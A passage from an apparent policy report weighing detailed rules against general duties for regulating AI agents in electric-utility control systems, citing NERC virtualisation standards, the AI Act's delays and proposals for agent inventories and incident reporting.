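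The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional association for industrial control, also proposed "bright-line criteria", or clear limits, to inform regulation of AI in critical infrastructure. Such limits would help most where current advice is vague. For example, the May 2026 guidance does not define "low-risk", so a regulator would struggle to show that an operator had ignored the guidance.

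### The case for relying on existing duties

Detailed rules take a long time to write, and agents change quickly. NERC asked FERC to approve its virtualisation standards in July 2024, but they will not take effect until 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April, although the 24-month formula it quotes seems to lead to 1 July. Either way, the last stages alone will have taken nearly four years, and virtualisation was already common in ordinary data centres. A rule on agents that took as long could describe products that are no longer sold.

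Detailed law can also depend on standards that do not exist yet. Legislators set the AI Act's deadline before the standards were written, then had to postpone it because companies could not tell how to comply. General duties, such as giving each user only the access it needs, avoided this problem because they did not depend on a description of the technology.

Compliance also costs money and can discourage useful changes. A NERC white paper on testing new technology lists reliability standards among the obstacles to adoption and notes that utilities face substantial penalties for violations. A small utility might reject an agent that would help it find failing equipment because it could not afford to prove that the agent complied. But the same caution may also have kept unreliable agents out of control rooms.

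The objections apply most strongly to rules that specify how an agent must work. They apply less to a rule that operators must know which agents they have, what those agents can change and who approved that access, because this information does not depend on which model an agent uses. NERC could extend its requirements for authorising people to cover agents explicitly, and could require utilities to report serious disruptions caused by their own agents. Most of the cost would fall on companies that do not yet have this information, which are also least able to control their agents.

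A general requirement for human approval is harder to justify, because its value depends on how well people review proposals and how much time the process allows. Regulators also know too little about where agents are used to estimate what the requirement would cost. New York's inquiry into utilities' use of AI could supply some of that information.
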